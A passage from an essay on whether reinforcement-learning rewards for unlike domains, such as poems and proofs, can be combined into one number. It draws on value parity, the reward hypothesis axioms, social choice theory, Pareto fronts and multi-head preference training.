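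Ignoring every gap of less than half a point would mean that P+ no longer counts as better than P. If we ignore such gaps only between a poem and a proof, P+ still beats P by 0.01 and neither poem is better or worse than Q, which fits all the judgements. But the ranking then depends on this rule as well as the scores, and a training algorithm that receives only the scores will not apply the rule. The rule also doesn't help if two poems are on a par, as an ornate poem about snow and a plain one may be.

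Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, similarly concludes that the numerical model economists use for preferences can't represent two items when neither is better and they aren't equally good, so she proposes a different model.

The lack of a common unit is a lesser problem, because items can be ranked without one. To use an example from *Hard Choices*, pie with cream can be better than pie without, even though it is hard to believe that it is exactly 1.43 units more pleasurable. If some pairs are on a par or incomparable, however, there is no complete ranking.

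### People choose anyway

People who choose between unlike goods may not have ranked them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang imagines choosing to visit Lisbon instead of Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference while thinking it over. The choice looks the same in each case. Similarly, a preference dataset that records only that a judge picked the poem doesn't show which of these happened.

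We could at least use votes to test whether a single score fits. Suppose judges split evenly between P and Q but prefer P+ to P in 90 of 100 comparisons. If one set of Bradley-Terry scores described all their choices, P+ would also beat Q about 90 times in 100. If it won only 55 times, the scores would fail as the small-improvement argument leads us to expect. But Xing's model of attention predicts the same pattern if judges look less closely when they compare a poem with a proof, so we could not tell from the votes alone whether the cause was parity or inattention.

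Limited money and time also force decisions. An editor with one free page must print P or Q, and a developer with a fixed budget must give poems and proofs some relative weight. Neither decision requires one domain to be better. The encyclopedia describes Amartya Sen's distinction between choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative and choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. By the second standard, the editor can justify printing either.

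Aristotle was similarly practical. According to Chang, he denied that money measures all value but suggested that a stipulated currency could serve well enough "for practical purposes". An exchange rate between poem rewards and proof rewards might be defensible for the same reason, as long as nobody mistakes it for a fact about the relative value of poems and proofs.

Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that a comparison with no practical function has no truth value. She calls the project of ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang answers that we sometimes need such comparisons, and mixed training may be an example. However, needing an answer doesn't guarantee that there is one. Someone might go bankrupt if Mozart proves more creative than Michelangelo, but that doesn't affect who was more creative.

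Allowing any choice that isn't worse can leave a person worse off. Someone who has P+ may swap it for Q, since Q is not worse, and then swap Q for P for the same reason. Each swap seems permissible, but the person ends up with P, which is worse than P+. A fixed score for each item prevents this, because two swaps that never lower the score can't end in a loss. This is a good reason to use a consistent ranking, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is correct. A person can also avoid the loss without a score. Broome suggests that choosing a legal career over a musical one also means rejecting any worse musical career. Likewise, someone who swapped P+ for Q and stood by that decision would keep Q when offered P.

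Chang thinks that choosing can also create a ranking. In a hard choice, we may *commit* to an option and so give ourselves a new reason for it. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of three potential partners, Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. Committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend your life with, but merely drifting into a relationship with him creates no such reason, and the three remain on a par. If Chang is right, some rankings exist only after someone has committed, so collecting more opinions beforehand would not reveal them.

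### Chang's proposal for AI

Chang has applied these ideas to AI. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), she argues that if machines can't internalise human values, we must accept that their use to us is limited. In the 2025 talk that Cheng describes, Chang identified two mistakes in AI design. The first is to replace a value with a proxy that isn't itself a value, as when a hiring program looks for CVs like those of current staff. The second is to assume that options can only be better, worse or equal. Developers often choose weights for several criteria, then adjust them until the results look acceptable. Chang objects that this still leaves no room for parity.

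Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes building machines that recognise hard choices. She argues that a coin toss is permissible when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but that two options being on a par never by itself makes it permissible. Wang quotes her as saying that the machine "should halt its processing and await human input". She now leads a project to develop this approach, which a UKRI grant for AI safety research supports, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

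Stephen Downes, responding to one of her columns, objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That is true, but it doesn't answer the point about scores, because a reward model can use thousands of features and still return one number.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) think parity would make matters harder for robots. One reason is that parity isn't transitive. P can be on a par with Q, and Q with P+, even though P+ is better than P. Another reason is that a fully autonomous robot can't make the kind of commitment that Chang recommends in hard choices.

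Wang agrees with Chang that systems designed to optimise can't recognise hard choices, but he criticises her argument. She doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, although language models can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. (Wang distinguishes this from facing a hard choice.) She also doesn't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices, when people have long let ordinary software make decisions without that ability. Stopping for human input can also defeat the purpose of automation. For example, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

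Wang suggests using several reward models that give slightly different weights to the same objectives. The system prefers an option only if all the models do, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. Suppose a poem scores 8 for originality and 4 for usefulness, while a proof scores 4 and 8. One model gives originality 45% of the weight and the other gives it 55%:

| Poem's originality | Poem and proof, 45% weight | Poem and proof, 55% weight | Result |
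|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 5.80 and 6.20 | 6.20 and 5.80 | Hard choice |
| 8.2 | 5.89 and 6.20 | 6.31 and 5.80 | Hard choice |
| 9.0 | 6.25 and 6.20 | 6.75 and 5.80 | Poem preferred |

The slight improvement raises the poem's score in both models but doesn't settle the choice, as in the small-improvement argument. Wang presented this as a concept and did not test it. Someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible, and a wide enough range would make almost every choice hard.

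It would be impractical for a person to judge every poem against every proof in a large training run, but a person could choose the relative weight of the two domains. Wang describes a similar division of labour in the allocation of donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules and compared their effects on total deaths, regional fairness and how far organs travelled. They could eliminate any rule that another rule matched or beat on every measure, but they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once adopted, any of the remaining rules produces a single ranking of patients whenever a liver becomes available.

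## Must the reward be a single number?

The researchers who compared rules for allocating livers did not add their measures together. A developer could likewise keep poem rewards and proof rewards separate, as a list of numbers (a *vector*) instead of a single number (a *scalar*). Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether a vector is ever necessary.

### The case for one number

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of one numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder suggestion that maximizing even a simple reward in a rich environment would produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. An agent that earned a point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about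 tides, tools and how to persuade people to help. That suggestion could be true even if no reward could capture some goals. The paper also states that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" when goals conflict, and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalize.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the reward hypothesis assumes. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles among them, and proves that a reward function can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

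| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, you prefer one or are indifferent |
| Transitivity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z |
| Independence | Mixing X and Y with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which you prefer |
| Continuity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y |
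| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before X and Y multiplies the strength of your preference by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. The fifth matters only for longer interactions, where it lets the value of the whole interaction be a sum of rewards for its parts. Suppose a user wants two poems, one rhymed and one unrhymed, in either order. The value of rhyme in the second poem then depends on whether the first one rhymed, which breaks the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks of this kind that no reward based only on the latest step can express.

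Continuity would even give poems and proofs a common unit. Suppose a developer can release an update that improves the model's proofs, an update that improves its poems, or no update, and prefers them in that order. Continuity implies that, for some probability $p$, the developer is indifferent between the poem update for certain and a gamble that gives the proof update with probability $p$ and no update otherwise. If $p$ is 0.25, the poem update is worth a quarter as much as the proof update to this developer.

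So anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms already has an exchange rate. But the theorem takes those preferences as given, and judges who compare two responses to the same prompt don't supply them. The rate also reflects only what one developer wants. Another developer could satisfy all five axioms with a $p$ of 0.9.

### Which axioms the critics reject

Anyone who accepts all five axioms must accept that one number is enough, so critics have to reject at least one axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom, citing Chang on values that can't be compared. They would keep reward, but want researchers who use it to know what they are giving up.

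Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply directly to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. One of their examples is a *lexicographic* order, which, like alphabetical order in a dictionary, uses the second measure only when options tie on the first. If proofs come first, no improvement in poetry can make up for any loss in proofs, so there is no break-even gamble and continuity fails. Vamplew and colleagues also use the argument about generality against Silver and colleagues. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but the reverse is not true.

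Minimum standards conflict with independence as well as continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example, adapted here to poems and proofs. A developer wants the best poems from a model that gets at least 60% of its proofs right. Model J gets 60% right and scores 5 on poems, while model K gets 50% right and scores 9. The developer picks J, because K fails the standard. Now suppose J or K will handle only half of the prompts, and a third model, with 90% on proofs and 5 on poems, will handle the rest. The combination with J averages 75% on proofs and 5 on poems, and the combination with K averages 70% and 7. Both meet the standard, so the developer now prefers the combination with K.

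I see nothing irrational in that reversal, since the third model's proofs make up for K's. But it means that no single reward can represent the developer's goal.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if a single reward ranks every policy in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too. So, apart from trivial cases, a single reward can't reproduce a lexicographic order, a minimum standard or a rule that judges a policy by its worst reward.

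Their result requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. This is sensible because training rarely finds the best policy. If the reward only has to rank one chosen policy highest, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always acts the same way in the same state. But the developer would need to know the right balance between poems and proofs before writing such a reward.

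### Domains as voters

Economists have studied the same problem with people in place of domains. Each person scores every option, and a rule turns the scores into one ranking. In our case the options are versions of a model, and each version gets one score for poetry and one for proof. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats the principles behind such rules as limits on what information the rules may use. For example, if the unit of the poem scores is arbitrary, changing it must not change the ranking.

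d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, work out which rules are left under different limits. They assume at least three options and require the rule to work for any scores. It must rank one version above another if it is better in one domain and no worse in the other. And it must rank any two versions by their own scores alone, ignoring the rest, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

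If each domain's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are in same-prompt preference data, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which one domain decides every conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved this for voters who only rank the options, and Sen extended it to voters who give scores (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*).

With two domains, the argument is short. Suppose the rule once ranks a version with better poems above a version with better proofs. By changing the zeros and units, we can make the lead in poems tiny and the lead in proofs enormous. This must not change the ranking, and the conditions also imply that it doesn't matter which versions are involved, so the version with better poems must rank higher in every such conflict. The small-improvement argument again shows that the rule can't treat all these conflicts as ties. If it did, a slightly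 improved copy of the first version, still behind on proofs, would also tie with the second, although it must rank above the original.

GDPO and other normalizers avoid dictatorship by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. They divide scores by the spread of all the scores in a group, so adding a third option can change how the other two rank.

More information about how scores compare across domains allows better rules. If the domains share a unit but not a zero, and the rule must treat them equally, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that it has to add up the scores. If equal treatment isn't required, the rule can also give the scores unequal weights. If the domains share levels, so that we can tell whether a poem is better than a proof but not by how much, a few further conditions lead to *leximin*. This rule ranks versions by their score in their weaker domain, and uses the other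 domain only to break ties.

Products suit a different case, where the scores in every domain are positive and measured from a true zero, but each domain has its own unit. Multiplying all the poem scores by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. The table compares version X, which scores 3 on poems and 8 on proofs, with version Y, which scores 5 on both.

| | X: poems, proofs | Y: poems, proofs | Higher sum | Higher product | Higher minimum |
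|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3, 8 | 5, 5 | X (11 to 10) | Y (25 to 24) | Y (5 to 3) |
| Poem scores times 10 | 30, 8 | 50, 5 | Y (55 to 38) | Y (250 to 240) | X (8 to 5) |
| Poem scores plus 10 | 13, 8 | 15, 5 | X (21 to 20) | X (104 to 75) | X (8 to 5) |

Changing the unit of the poems' scores reverses the rankings by sum and by minimum, but not by product. Changing the zero point of those scores reverses the rankings by product and by minimum, but not by sum.

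A product therefore needs a meaningful zero. A success rate on proofs has one, since zero means no correct proofs, but a Bradley-Terry score for a poem doesn't. Negative scores are also a problem, because two negative scores multiply to a positive number. Giving both domains the same zero doesn't help if that zero can move. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if scores can take any value and we may add the same constant to both domains' scores, separate units again lead to dictatorship.

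A true zero for poems also seems hard to construct. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes the standard method, which compares objects that can be combined so that their quantities add up, as lengths do when we lay sticks end to end. Printing two mediocre poems one after the other doesn't add their quality together to make a good one.

If every poem score doubles, someone may have changed the unit, or the poems may be twice as good. Sen's framework makes the rule respond the same way to both, which is a reasonable objection to this whole approach. Nebel's alternative can tell the two cases apart by replacing the numbers with the properties they stand for. But a developer who sees only reward scores can't tell them apart, so the restrictions still apply in practice.

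### How a weighted sum picks a point

Suppose a developer has trained five versions of a model. None beats another at both poems and proofs, so they form a *Pareto front*, the set of achievable results in which one domain can improve only if another gets worse. The developer multiplies each version's poem score by 0.8 and adds its proof score.

| Version | Poems | Proofs | Weighted sum | Weighted sum after doubling the poem scores |
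|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 9.4 | **15.8** |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | **10.4** | 12.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

The weight $w$ on poems is the exchange rate, in proof points per poem point. Moving from version 5 to version 4 loses half a proof point for each poem point gained. Moving from 4 to 2 loses one, and moving from 2 to 1 loses two. The developer should keep moving as long as the loss per poem point is below $w$, so a weight of 0.8 leads to version 4. On a smooth front, the same reasoning leads to the point where the slope is $-w$.

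Doubling the poem scores has the same effect as raising the weight to 1.6, so version 2 now wins even though neither the models nor the stated weight has changed.

Version 3, the most balanced of the five, never wins. It beats version 2 only if $w$ is below 2/3 and beats version 4 only if $w$ is above 1.5. Its point lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from version 2 to version 4. Vamplew and colleagues give such dents as a reason to reject scalar reward.

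A developer might prefer version 3 because it gives everyone adequate work of both kinds. A defender of weighted sums can answer that nobody needs version 3, since sending half of the users to version 2 and half to version 4 raises the average from 5 to 5.5 in both domains. But the users sent to version 2 would get proofs that average only 3. A single number could still capture the developer's preference if the scorer looked at everything a user received and rewarded, say, the lower of the two results, but not if it added up separate rewards for separate responses.

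### Choosing the weights later

A developer could keep the rewards separate and let whoever uses the model choose the weights, instead of fixing them before training. Vamplew and colleagues recommend this because goals change. Shen, Xia and colleagues tried it with language models in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2026, first released in October 2025).

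They gave one model several output layers, or *heads*, one for each objective. All the heads use the same network beneath them. Each head learns by DPO from preference pairs for its own objective, and the shared network learns from all of them. To choose the next token, the model computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the list of scores that head $i$ gives to the possible tokens, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The user can change the weights $w_i$ without any retraining.

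In one experiment, the two objectives were to solve maths problems correctly and to explain them in a way that a language model rated as engaging. Scores are out of 100, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.1 | 50.1 |
| DPO on all the pairs together | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| DPO with fixed weights for the objectives | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Accuracy head only | 73.5 | 86.7 |
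| Engagement head only | 72.7 | 88.4 |
| Both heads, equal weights | 72.5 | 87.3 |

Engagement improved a great deal, but the weights on the heads control little of that gain. Shifting all the weight from one head to the other changes accuracy by 0.9 points and engagement by 1.7. Most of the gain must come from the shared network, where the researchers had already fixed the balance by giving the objectives equal weights and equal amounts of data.

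Separating the objectives helped most when they conflicted. On pairs where the more helpful answer was the less honest one, ordinary DPO on the pooled data lowered helpfulness from 58.0 to 34.0 and honesty from 30.4 to 7.3. With two equally weighted heads, the scores were 61.2 for helpfulness and 35.3 for honesty. The older method with fixed weights did almost as well, at about 61 and 34, so keeping the preference labels apart seems to matter more than having separate heads. In a tutoring experiment, the equally weighted heads were slightly less accurate than ordinary DPO (68.9 against 70.4) and about as engaging.

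Shen and colleagues also tried a stronger control, in which the model proposes several versions of the next step in its answer and a reward model for one objective picks the best. With the multi-head maths model, picking for accuracy gave 80.0 on accuracy and 85.5 on engagement, while picking for engagement gave 72.1 and 90.6. The user can choose which objective to favour for each request.

All these objectives are qualities of the same response. The test closest to the case of poems and proofs used five heads, two for maths and three for general answers. All five scores rose, though helpfulness and honesty gained only 0.6 points each.

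With one head for poems and one for proofs, a user would have little to decide, since someone who wants a poem would put all the weight on the poem head. But the two domains would still compete over the shared network, and the developer would set their weights during training, much as when developers merge specialists by distillation.

### Floors, priorities and the worst domain

Other rules do without weights. The table applies five rules to the five versions above, before and after a change to the poem scores.

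| Rule | Choice | Poem scores doubled | 10 added to poem scores | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on poems | 4 | 2 | 4 | The weight |
| Product | 3 | 3 | 4 | Where each zero lies |
| Best result in the worst domain | 3 | 4 | 5 | How to compare levels |
| At least 5 on proofs, then the best poems | 3 | 3 | 3 | The floor |
| Proofs first, poems to break ties | 5 | 5 | 5 | The order |

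A minimum standard for proofs is attractive because people can state it in terms they understand, such as a share of correct answers, and it stays the same when the poem scores change. A minimum standard for poems would be harder to maintain because a new reward model could shift it without anyone noticing, so people would have to set it by judging actual poems.

Floors also imply a rate of exchange between the domains. If the developer can send users to different versions, the best way to average 5 on proofs is to send 60% to version 2 and 40% to version 4, which gives 6 on poems. Raising the floor to 6 lowers the poem score to 5. At this floor, the developer gives up one poem point for each proof point, and should check whether that seems a fair trade. Floors can also be impossible to meet. If the developer wanted at least 6 in both domains and picked the version that met the most floors,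 version 3 would come last, because it meets neither floor while each of the others meets one.

Bai and colleagues use a form of minimum standard in their mixed run. If a response fails any criterion marked as essential, its checklist reward drops to zero. For writing, however, they add the checklist reward to two others, so a fluent response that fails an essential criterion can still earn some reward. The person who marks criteria as essential sets this standard separately for each prompt.

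Strict priorities have the neatest theory. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result by Melvin Hausner from the 1950s. If preferences satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except continuity, expected utility can still represent them, but each utility is a vector and we compare vectors lexicographically. The entries need no common unit. The paper applies this to safety, with an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe gamble. It also shows that the best policies under strict priorities keep many convenient properties of scalar reward that the best policies under constraints lose.

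A strict priority between poems and proofs is hard to defend. If proofs came first, a version of the model that solves 80.01% of them would beat one that solves 80.00%, even if its poems were gibberish. Poems would matter only when two versions tied exactly on proofs, which almost never happens. Some algorithms let the first objective fall slightly short of its best, but someone must still choose a number for how far.

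Priorities make more sense within one task, and a carefully chosen weight can imitate them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful documents, where both range from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always beats a worthless one. When two answers are closer in quality, the bonus can reverse their order. For example, an answer worth 0.4 with a full bonus gets 0.65 and beats an answer worth 0.6 with no bonus. The researchers tried several weights on 768 groups of saved attempts to see how often this happened, and they chose the weight without looking at the final test scores. Other developers could easily run the same check.

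Maximizing the worst domain protects whichever domain is behind, but someone has to say which one that is. Even with comparable levels, it lets the weakest domain overrule all the others for the sake of a tiny gain. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of compromises that rank options by

$$-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the score in domain $i$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, this ranks options as a plain sum does, and when $\gamma$ is large it looks almost entirely at the worst domain. For the five versions, $\gamma = 0.1$ gives a tie between versions 2 and 4, as equal weights do, and $\gamma = 1$ picks version 3. The developer now has to choose $\gamma$, and its meaning depends on the unit of the scores.

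### Who should choose

Each of these rules still leaves someone to decide how to trade one reward against another, and some people are better placed to do that than others. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the engineers who build a system are usually not experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for its use. They propose training a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs, then letting an overseer pick one, watch the results and adjust the choice. Keeping the rewards separate helps the overseer, who can question a result more easily when it shows that poems fell by two points and proofs rose by one than when it shows only that a combined score rose.

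For a large language model, a full set of policies would be expensive to train, but a developer could train a few versions with different weights and publish their scores in each domain. People who use the model for both kinds of work could then say which version they preferred. They would be comparing whole models, so nobody would have to assign a number to a poem.

Supporters of scalar reward have moved in a similar direction. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a later proposal by Silver and Sutton, in which a neural network combines many signals into a single reward according to what the user wants. The agent still maximizes one number, but the user helps decide what goes into it. This suits an agent that works for one person, but when many people share a model, a user who only asks for poems has no reason to keep the model good at the proofs other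 users will need.
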